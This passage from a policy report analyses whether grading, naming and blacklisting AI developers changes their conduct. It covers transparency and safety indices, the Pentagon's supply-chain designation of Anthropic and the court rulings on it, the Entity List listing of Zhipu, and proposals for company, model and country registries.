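It is also unclear whether companies responded to public exposure or simply to being asked for information. If grading in 2023 had embarrassed companies into improving, those graded that year should have done better in 2024 than newcomers. The eight companies in both editions raised their scores by 19 points on average, but the six newcomers scored only about one point lower than the eight. This comparison is rough, because four of the newcomers published their models' weights, and companies that did so tended to score higher.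 The newcomers had also volunteered, and may have prepared after seeing what happened to others. Still, the result fits the simpler explanation that companies disclose more when researchers ask them specific questions and give them time to answer.

### What the fall in 2025 means

The drop from 58 to about 40, like the earlier rise, is a poor measure of change. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced 55 of the 100 questions, altered 36 and made several of them stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities very broadly, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to improve. The index also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half.

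Participation also fell. The researchers approached 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, which may be partly because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

But some of the decline was real. Meta submitted reports in both years, yet its score fell from 60 to 31. It had published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions that it had revealed a year earlier. These cases are better evidence than the average score because they show companies withholding kinds of information they had once published. The researchers could have measured the general trend by also scoring the 2025 companies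 on the old questions.

### Lapses that companies later corrected

In 2025 Google was late in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite public commitments to release such documents. Stanford HAI reports that the delay led to scrutiny from British lawmakers. Their criticism cannot have prompted the first version of the card, which Google published in April, about four months before the lawmakers' open letter. Earlier complaints in the press may have led Google to publish sooner, or it may have published the card when it was finished. We would need to know Google's planned publication date to tell which.

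xAI's case is a little more informative. In December 2024 it was one of three companies in the AI Safety Index that had signed the Seoul commitments but had no safety framework. It told the institute that one was coming. It had produced only a draft by July 2025, having missed its deadline for a final version, and campaigners and journalists pointed this out. By that November it had published the framework.

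The other two companies without a framework in 2024 were Meta and Zhipu. Meta had also published one by November 2025. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had not done so by June 2026, even though the Future of Life Institute had specifically told it to publish the framework it had promised. Two American companies therefore acted after this kind of criticism, while a Chinese one did not. Public exposure may work better on companies whose customers and lawmakers read the criticism, but the difference could also come from the laws each company faces.

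The material xAI published also did little to constrain the company. Reviewers found in July 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about releasing a model. This resembles the cosmetic compliance of governments that pass laws to get off a blacklist.

Whistleblowing policies allow a similar comparison. OpenAI published its policy only after journalists revealed that it contained very restrictive terms against criticising the company. In July 2025 the institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs too. A year later Anthropic had done so, Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or related documents, and xAI had published nothing. Anthropic's publication is stronger evidence of the institute's influence than OpenAI's, because the institute had asked for exactly that step. But only one of the four companies fully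 complied with a request that would have taken little effort. Reviewers also criticised Meta for continuing to enforce an agreement that stopped a former employee from speaking against it.

### Law and customers as rival explanations

New laws could explain many of the same changes. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed laws that require transparency about the risks of frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller safety frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. Four of the five companies that had published a framework by then were American, and the fifth, Google DeepMind, was American-owned.

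The law does not fully explain which companies published safety frameworks. xAI had a draft before California's law passed in September 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by 2024. Mistral, which is based in France and subject to EU law, had published none by June 2026. The Seoul pledge probably explains some of the early documents, and legal duties some of the later ones. The grades may have made the pledge and the legal duties harder to ignore, but nobody has measured how much difference they made.

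Customers also put pressure on companies. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the transparency index because customers had asked about their products. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can demand answers before they sign a contract. What companies disclose also fits this explanation. In 2024 they earned 89 per cent of the available points for documentation that helps customers use a model, but only 15 per cent for information about its effects on society. Studies of share prices found the same pattern, with prices falling after companies harmed customers but mostly not reacting to harm to outsiders.

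Competition can also discourage companies from improving safety. Anthropic and OpenAI tied their safety commitments to what their rivals do. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and that loss probably matters much more to it than the difference between a C+ and a C.

Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. They suggest that big developers want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim for a high rank. If so, a blacklist might influence them more than a scorecard, because it would focus attention on the bottom. The five may instead have scored alike because they face similar legal risks and sell similar products.

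### Finding a comparison group

The effect of these grades is hard to measure, mainly because the graders cover nearly every leading developer. With few similar ungraded companies for comparison, any improvement could be due to the grades, the law, customers or the models' growing abilities. Grading did not stop companies from weakening their pledges, but the record cannot show whether they would have weakened them sooner without it.

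An older study of face recognition came closer to solving this problem. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published evidence that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the systems again a year later, all three had narrowed the gap considerably. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found gaps about as large as the other three had shown in 2018. Bommasani and colleagues cite this work as a model for judging their own index.

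Five companies are a small sample, and the three that Buolamwini and Gebru named may have been more willing to improve for other reasons. But the contrast is good evidence that naming a company can lead it to fix a specific fault. The fault was easier to fix than most in the AI Safety Index. Engineers could measure and correct it without giving up the product, whereas a company that pledged to pause could lose its lead.

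Interviews can help where no comparison group exists. Lauren Kogen studied the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights Index, which graded 26 technology and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression. She read the organisers' internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 campaign groups. She concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. People who deal with an index may overstate its importance, but they can say who used a bad grade in an internal argument and what changed afterwards.

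The Future of Life Institute, which already writes recommendations for each company, could also run an experiment by sending each company its full list privately and publishing a random half of it. If companies acted on the published recommendations faster than the private ones, that would show that publicity has an effect beyond that of the advice alone.

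## Governments that blacklist AI companies

Governments can back a blacklist with legal penalties, while researchers who grade AI companies can only embarrass them. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. The US Commerce Department has been adding Chinese AI developers to its Entity List since 2019, and in September 2026 American security agencies named six Chinese companies for training their models on American ones. These listings show how developers respond when a listing threatens their business, although safety was not the main aim of any of them.

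### The dispute over two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

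That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of the lawsuits that followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that the writers of existing law did not foresee.

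On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

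### From social media posts to a formal designation

President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin called this a secondary boycott. It would have forced defence contractors to stop using Claude even in non-military work.

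The formal designation covered less. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a supply-chain risk, and the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove it. Hegseth invoked two laws, which define the risk differently:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Concern in 2010 about attacks through global technology suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
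| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review such orders |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

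### The government's reasons and Judge Lin's answer

Emil Michael, the under-secretary who was negotiating the contract, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He objected to the two restrictions and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and said that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this complaint to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

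Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down Claude once the department has installed it. The government argued instead that the department could no longer trust Anthropic not to secretly tamper with a future version.

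Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. One email was especially damaging to the government. The day after Hegseth's determination, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with uses in cybersecurity.

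Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a vital military system reserves control over lawful uses of it. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a much weaker ground for stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian work.

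### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, made under Section 4713, while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. The designation therefore remained in force, although Lin had blocked everything else.

In its final ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic could build new restrictions into each version, and the department could not keep using an old one forever. In the majority's view, this counted as a risk that "any person" might "manipulate" the product. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic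 does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", it should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, not limits that a supplier states openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

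On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

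The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But they also disagreed about motive. Anthropic seems to have been singled out, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, yet designated no other American developer. However, Anthropic differed from its rivals in two ways, having refused the term and criticised the department in public. The refusal can explain why the department wanted another supplier, but not the boycott or the ban at agencies with no military role. Lin's account of those measures as punishment is more convincing.

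### Predicted losses and later revenue

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner had switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

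*Wired*'s report on the court filings, *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, described some of the affected deals. One customer paused a $15 million contract. Two financial firms refused to close deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will, and another client halved a $10 million deal. Anthropic also lowered its forecast of annual public-sector revenue from more than $500 million to about $350 million. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses would now "put pencils down" on projects with Anthropic.

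Most did not, or not for long. Companies that grow quickly often report a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. The first two figures below come from Particle News and BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion* (2026), and the October figure from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Run rate |
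|---|---|
| February | About $14 billion |
| 5 March | More than $19 billion |
| 30 September | About $71 billion |
| 31 October | About $81 billion |

The increase in October alone was 20 times the original forecast for the whole public sector. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the second quarter, according to Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026). By the end of October, 11,900 customers were each paying more than $100,000 a year, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

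These figures do not prove that Anthropic exaggerated. Its largest prediction assumed that the boycott and the government-wide ban would stand, but Lin suspended both after 27 days, so she gave the later revenue little weight. Fast-growing demand for AI could also have hidden a substantial loss. A shortfall of 2 per cent in third-quarter revenue would be about $340 million, more than twice the forecast public-sector loss, and nobody could detect it in a figure that had just risen by 45 per cent.

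### The label and the ban

Lin's injunction makes it possible to separate the effect of the label from that of most of the penalties. From 26 March Anthropic was still officially a supply-chain risk under section 4713, but contractors were now barred only from using its models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained. Anthropic's run rate later quadrupled. The label therefore cannot have driven away many customers by itself, and those who hesitated in March were probably more afraid of losing their own military contracts than of being associated with Anthropic.

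This fits Julia Morse's theory that markets react only to a listing body they find credible. Many customers could read that the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and had no reason to expect Claude to fail in their own offices. Some consumers evidently sided with the company. Booth reported that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement.

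Anthropic still treats the government as a commercial danger. In its prospectus for a share sale, it warned of "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is weak evidence of a real loss, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus. Anthropic also warned there that AI could pose "existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

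### Whether Anthropic or its rivals gave way

The designation did not make Anthropic drop the two restrictions. Anthropic was still defending both when the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon had won more through ordinary bargaining, since Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions before Hegseth threatened to list it. Anthropic cared most about the two that remained, and said that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

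Its rivals were more accommodating. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the designation, so the designation cannot have caused that decision. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's post. The agreement allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said its contract and technical controls still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added a more explicit clause against surveillance of Americans.

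OpenAI's limits on weapons relied on existing law and on the department's own policies, which the government can change. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the law said. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

OpenAI may have wanted the business anyway, so its agreement is weak evidence of general deterrence. The evidence of fear among other contractors is better. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members worried about receiving the same treatment without any findings or process. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, called the September ruling "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and said it left contractors more uncertain. A company that has watched this dispute may never propose a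 restriction, and outsiders would have no way of noticing.

### What the Entity List restricts

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that the department believes are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation any goods, software or technology covered by American export rules, and the department often refuses. The rules also cover some foreign products made with American technology. But the list does not stop Americans from investing in a listed company or using its models, and it does not cover freely available research and software.

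A committee from several government departments can add a name to the list by majority vote, but must agree unanimously to remove one. A company that changes its conduct may therefore stay listed because a single department objects.

The US Commerce Department blacklisted SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese developers of face recognition, in October 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime still raised about $740 million in a Hong Kong share sale in December 2021. A separate US Treasury order barring Americans from investing briefly delayed the sale. As in Anthropic's case, investors responded more to the specific legal ban than to the label.

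The Pentagon keeps another list, of "Chinese military companies", which are ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had not given one of them, Hesai, a proper chance to respond. According to Lin's order, the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

### Zhipu after its listing

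In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, to its Entity List for helping to modernise China's armed forces through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

Its later record mostly supports the second claim. In March 2025 it announced more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) of new investment from backers including state funds in Hangzhou. In July it released GLM-4.5, a model that anyone could download. In January 2026 it raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong, and released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company also on the Entity List.

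Zhipu might have grown faster without the listing, and some foreign investors may have stayed away. But the listing added less than it seems to, because the United States had restricted sales of the most advanced chips to all of China since October 2022, so Zhipu's unlisted rivals faced the same shortage. Zhipu's success is therefore evidence that it could withstand the added effects of being listed, but it is weak evidence about whether the chip controls work.

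Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Zhipu stopped any military work, the conduct Commerce objected to. Its safety record is easier to follow, although Commerce was not trying to change it. Zhipu still lacks the safety framework it promised, but in the latest AI Safety Index it scored almost the same as Alibaba, which Commerce did not list alongside it, and above DeepSeek. The listing does not seem to have made Zhipu's safety practices better or worse than those of its Chinese competitors.

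### The distillation advisory

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

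An advisory does not restrict trade by itself, so this one is closer to a pure blacklist than the Entity List is. It can still help American companies decide which accounts to watch or close. In February, Anthropic had already publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The advisory is unlikely to embarrass the companies into stopping, because their own government does not regard the conduct as shameful. Sources disagree about how much the companies would lose by stopping. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar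 with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the six companies would lose their best way of catching up by following the advisory, which carries very little penalty for refusal.

The number of suspicious accounts that American developers detect would be a poor measure of the advisory's effect. It could fall because the companies had stopped or because they had become better at hiding, and it could rise simply because the developers were looking harder.

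### Why defiance was affordable

Anthropic and Zhipu could both replace what they lost by being blacklisted. Anthropic had thousands of commercial customers, and Zhipu had Chinese investors and a growing supply of Chinese chips. A small developer that depended on one military contract might have accepted the Pentagon's term before the dispute became public.

The government also weakened its threat by showing that it needed the product. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened to blacklist Anthropic. A supplier that hears this can expect the customer to come back. Within two months, officials were discussing Mythos with the company.

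It was also unclear what Anthropic had to do to escape the blacklisting, which gave it less reason to give way. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated Anthropic's refusal of the contract term as the reason for the exclusion, which suggests that accepting the term would have been enough. But government lawyers told Lin's court that, regardless of its contractual rights, the department feared secret changes to Claude. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by accepting the term.

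### Listings that pull against safety

The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety. If the designation had achieved its aim, the department could have used Claude in autonomous weapons even though Anthropic thought it too unreliable for them. The department has a safety argument too, since a model that refuses an order in combat could get soldiers killed. But the dispute was about who should decide, and neither the designation nor the lawsuits tested whether Claude was reliable enough.

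Other government action can discourage or encourage caution, depending on what officials object to. In June 2026 the government issued a separate order against Anthropic, and a commentator told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. A delay could give a company more time for testing. But the order could also lead companies to say less about what their models can do, if they believe that alarming results attract such orders.

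The Entity List can obstruct safety work. Zhipu, like anyone else, can use a method for detecting dangerous behaviour that an American developer has published, but if the method is too sensitive to publish, the developer may need a licence to share it with Zhipu, even when both governments would benefit from its use.

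## Proposals for listing AI developers, models or countries

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several lists that, unlike the government lists, are meant mainly to make AI development safer. Some would cover companies, others models or whole countries. Most resemble a register of approved parties more than a blacklist, but a developer removed from such a register could lose its market, just as a blacklisted developer might.

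### Naming companies

The most straightforward proposal is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposes that governments set compulsory safety standards, such as testing each model for dangerous abilities and letting outside experts examine it. A supervisory authority could then "name and shame" developers that failed to comply. Financial supervisors in the United States and the EU already publish the names of people and companies they penalise for insider trading.

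Anderljung and colleagues expect publicity to deter developers when a regulator combines it with other tools, such as fines. In the worst cases, the regulator could bar a developer from the market. Their example is a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals and ignores the regulator's instructions, causing billions of dollars of damage.

Governments have enacted only part of this plan. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) identifies the EU's AI Act as the main exception to a general lack of testing rules. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them and report serious incidents.

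Mehta proposes a different kind of company list, borrowed from banking. Regulators designate some banks as systemically important, meaning that their failure could damage the whole financial system, and hold them to stricter rules. Mehta would designate "Systemically Important AI Institutions" on similar grounds, such as how much computing power they control and how many other businesses depend on them. Safeguards such as independent audits and slower releases would also depend on a risk score for each model:

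risk score = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A powerful model kept in isolation would score almost zero, even though its developer could connect it to other systems within days. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for any highly capable model.

A company has less reason to fight this designation because it does not accuse the company of anything. But it does not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one of the same size. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot, because neither of the American agencies that would run the scheme can compel companies to report AI incidents. This gap in authority widened when the United States revoked Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order on AI safety.

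### Making unregistered models unsellable

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes listing models instead. Developers would have to give a national registry a confidential description of any model above a certain size and ability. The threshold would be slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The law would forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so customers would have good reason to demand proof of registration.

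*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2024) describes how customers could check that a model is registered. They could look it up in a public part of the registry, or developers could display a stamp like the padlock that browsers show for secure websites. Anyone who used an unregistered model in their business would risk a fine, which for a large company could be a substantial share of its turnover. American pharmacists have a similar duty to check that a prescription for controlled drugs comes from a licensed practitioner. Buyers would do much of the checking, so the government would not have to find every unregistered model itself.

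Registration would not mean that a model is safe. McKernon and colleagues want developers to disclose the results of any tests they run, but set no standard for passing, partly because they think current tests cannot prove safety. A developer could therefore register a model that had done badly in the developer's own tests. The stamp would be like a browser's padlock, which fraudulent websites can also have, and customers might mistake it for approval.

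The registry would also not cover models that a company uses only in-house, since developers would have to register a model only before releasing it. Mehta points out that companies often use their most capable versions internally first, where regulation is weakest. Executive Order 14110 required developers to share test results with the government, which was part of what the registry's supporters wanted, but that requirement ended when the order was revoked.

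*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier rules should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Listing companies would be harder to evade than listing models. A developer can withdraw a listed model and release a slightly altered one under a new name, but it cannot easily replace its own name, staff and data centres. However, listing a company hurts customers who use its harmless products, so a regulator may hesitate to do it. Listing one faulty model is a smaller penalty, which a regulator could impose sooner and lift once the developer had fixed the fault.

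### Certifying countries

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers an international organisation that would monitor governments as FATF does. Member countries could refuse to import AI from places the organisation had not certified, or share AI and computing power only with countries that took part.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify governments that adopt its standards and can enforce them. In one version, each government would license the largest models, the companies that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries chips.

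The plan's most original feature is that a country could be required to write the trade restrictions into its own law before being certified. Governments often leave it to others to punish an offender, because imposing penalties is costly. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government would have to change its law to spare an offender. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could break down if one major market left.

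Certification would reverse FATF's default, under which a country that has never been assessed can trade freely. A country that the AI organisation had never assessed would lose access to members' markets. Countries would therefore have a strong reason to join, but one careless developer could make a whole country lose its certificate, which would also affect developers there that had done nothing wrong.

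The international staff would mainly assess regulators rather than inspect developers, which would help keep trade secrets from rival countries. To persuade the leading AI countries to join, Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for advanced nuclear states. Those countries would then help judge themselves, and such judgements can be lenient, as the EU's tax list shows.

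The G7's Hiroshima process published a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar suggests that the process should grow as FATF did. The G7 founded FATF in 1989, and its members now include China. Shankar concedes that grey and black lists would not transfer easily to AI. He raises the possibility of limiting access to advanced AI or cloud computing in countries where its use seems risky, but this would penalise countries that use AI and might not affect those that build it.

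Progress on these international plans has been slow. Companies can now report through the OECD on how they follow the Hiroshima code, but reporting is voluntary. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), governments had not yet established a coordinated way to respond to AI risks worldwide. Governments have made more progress on a separate idea that Ho and colleagues discussed, an expert commission to assess the evidence. The UN General Assembly has agreed to create a scientific panel on AI.

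| Proposal | Listing body | Criterion | Evidence | Consequence | Way off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming companies (Anderljung and colleagues) | National supervisor | Breaking safety standards | Audits, inspections, accident reports | Publicity, fines, perhaps loss of market | None obvious, since the decision records a past breach |
| Designating important companies (Mehta) | National coordinator | Size and reach | Company reports, government assessment | Stricter safeguards | Presumably, becoming less important |
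| Registering models (McKernon and colleagues) | National government | Failure to register | Developer's own disclosures | Fines, loss of customers | Register |
| Certifying countries (Ho and colleagues; Trager and colleagues) | International organisation | Weak or unenforced rules | Assessment of laws and enforcement | Loss of trade in AI, perhaps chips | Meet the standards |
| Expanding the Hiroshima process (Shankar) | G7 countries | Risky use of AI | Not worked out | Less access to AI or cloud computing | Not worked out |

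### Who would have to act

Cloud companies could enforce a blacklist of developers almost immediately, because many developers rent their computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records of their largest AI customers, verify what those customers are doing and cut off any that break the rules. A cloud company can probably tell from billing and hardware data whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used. But it cannot tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test without access to the customer's code and data, so evidence that a developer skipped a test would have to come from elsewhere.

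Cloud companies also have very different incentives from banks that drop small clients in listed countries. A frontier developer is one of the most valuable customers a cloud company can have, and often a partner too. Microsoft partners with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both partner with Anthropic. If a regulator listed Google's AI division, Google would have to cut off its own staff. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such internal use, but a government would probably have to enforce them itself. They also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight.

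Chip suppliers would affect a listed developer more slowly, since it could keep using the chips it already owned. Business customers would have a clear duty under the registry proposal, but without that duty they might ignore a listing that did not affect the service they bought.

The share sales by SenseTime and Zhipu suggest that blacklisting alone may not deter investors. Insurers might respond more strongly if they had to pay for the damage a developer caused. Trager and colleagues want new liability rules alongside licensing, and an insurer covering that liability would have reason to charge a listed developer more or refuse to insure it.

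### Listing those that promise to comply

A listing body can also publish the names of companies that accept its rules, so readers can see which companies are missing. The EU does this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments on transparency, copyright and safety. Companies can follow the code to show they comply with the AI Act.

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not listed.

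Outsiders often cannot tell why a company is missing from the list of signatories to the EU code of practice. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. But the list names only signatories that agree to appear, and a company can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company can legally refuse to sign, but it must then show that it complies with the Act in some other way, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

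A signature is also weak evidence of good conduct, because companies have practical reasons to sign. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Google agreed to sign in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Legal deadlines probably also encourage companies to sign. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, by the end of July 2026. The matching legal duties took effect on 2 August.

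The AI Safety Index provides a rough check on the EU's list of signatories. Mistral signed the whole code and xAI signed its safety chapter, yet in July 2026 both scored below Meta, which did not sign. The index and the code measure different things, but a customer who used the EU's list to avoid careless developers would have rejected Meta and accepted Mistral.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of list differ. Suppose 10 of 100 developers are dangerous. Sixty careful developers and four dangerous ones sign a voluntary code. Separately, a regulator investigates and blacklists five dangerous developers and, by mistake, one careful one.

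| | Share of listed developers that are dangerous | Share of absent developers that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | 4 of 64 (6%) | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| Blacklist | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 94 (5%) |

Being blacklisted is strong evidence that a developer is dangerous. Not signing the code is weaker evidence and only a reason to ask questions. Signing the code is about as reassuring as staying off the blacklist, because some dangerous developers will sign and some will not be blacklisted.

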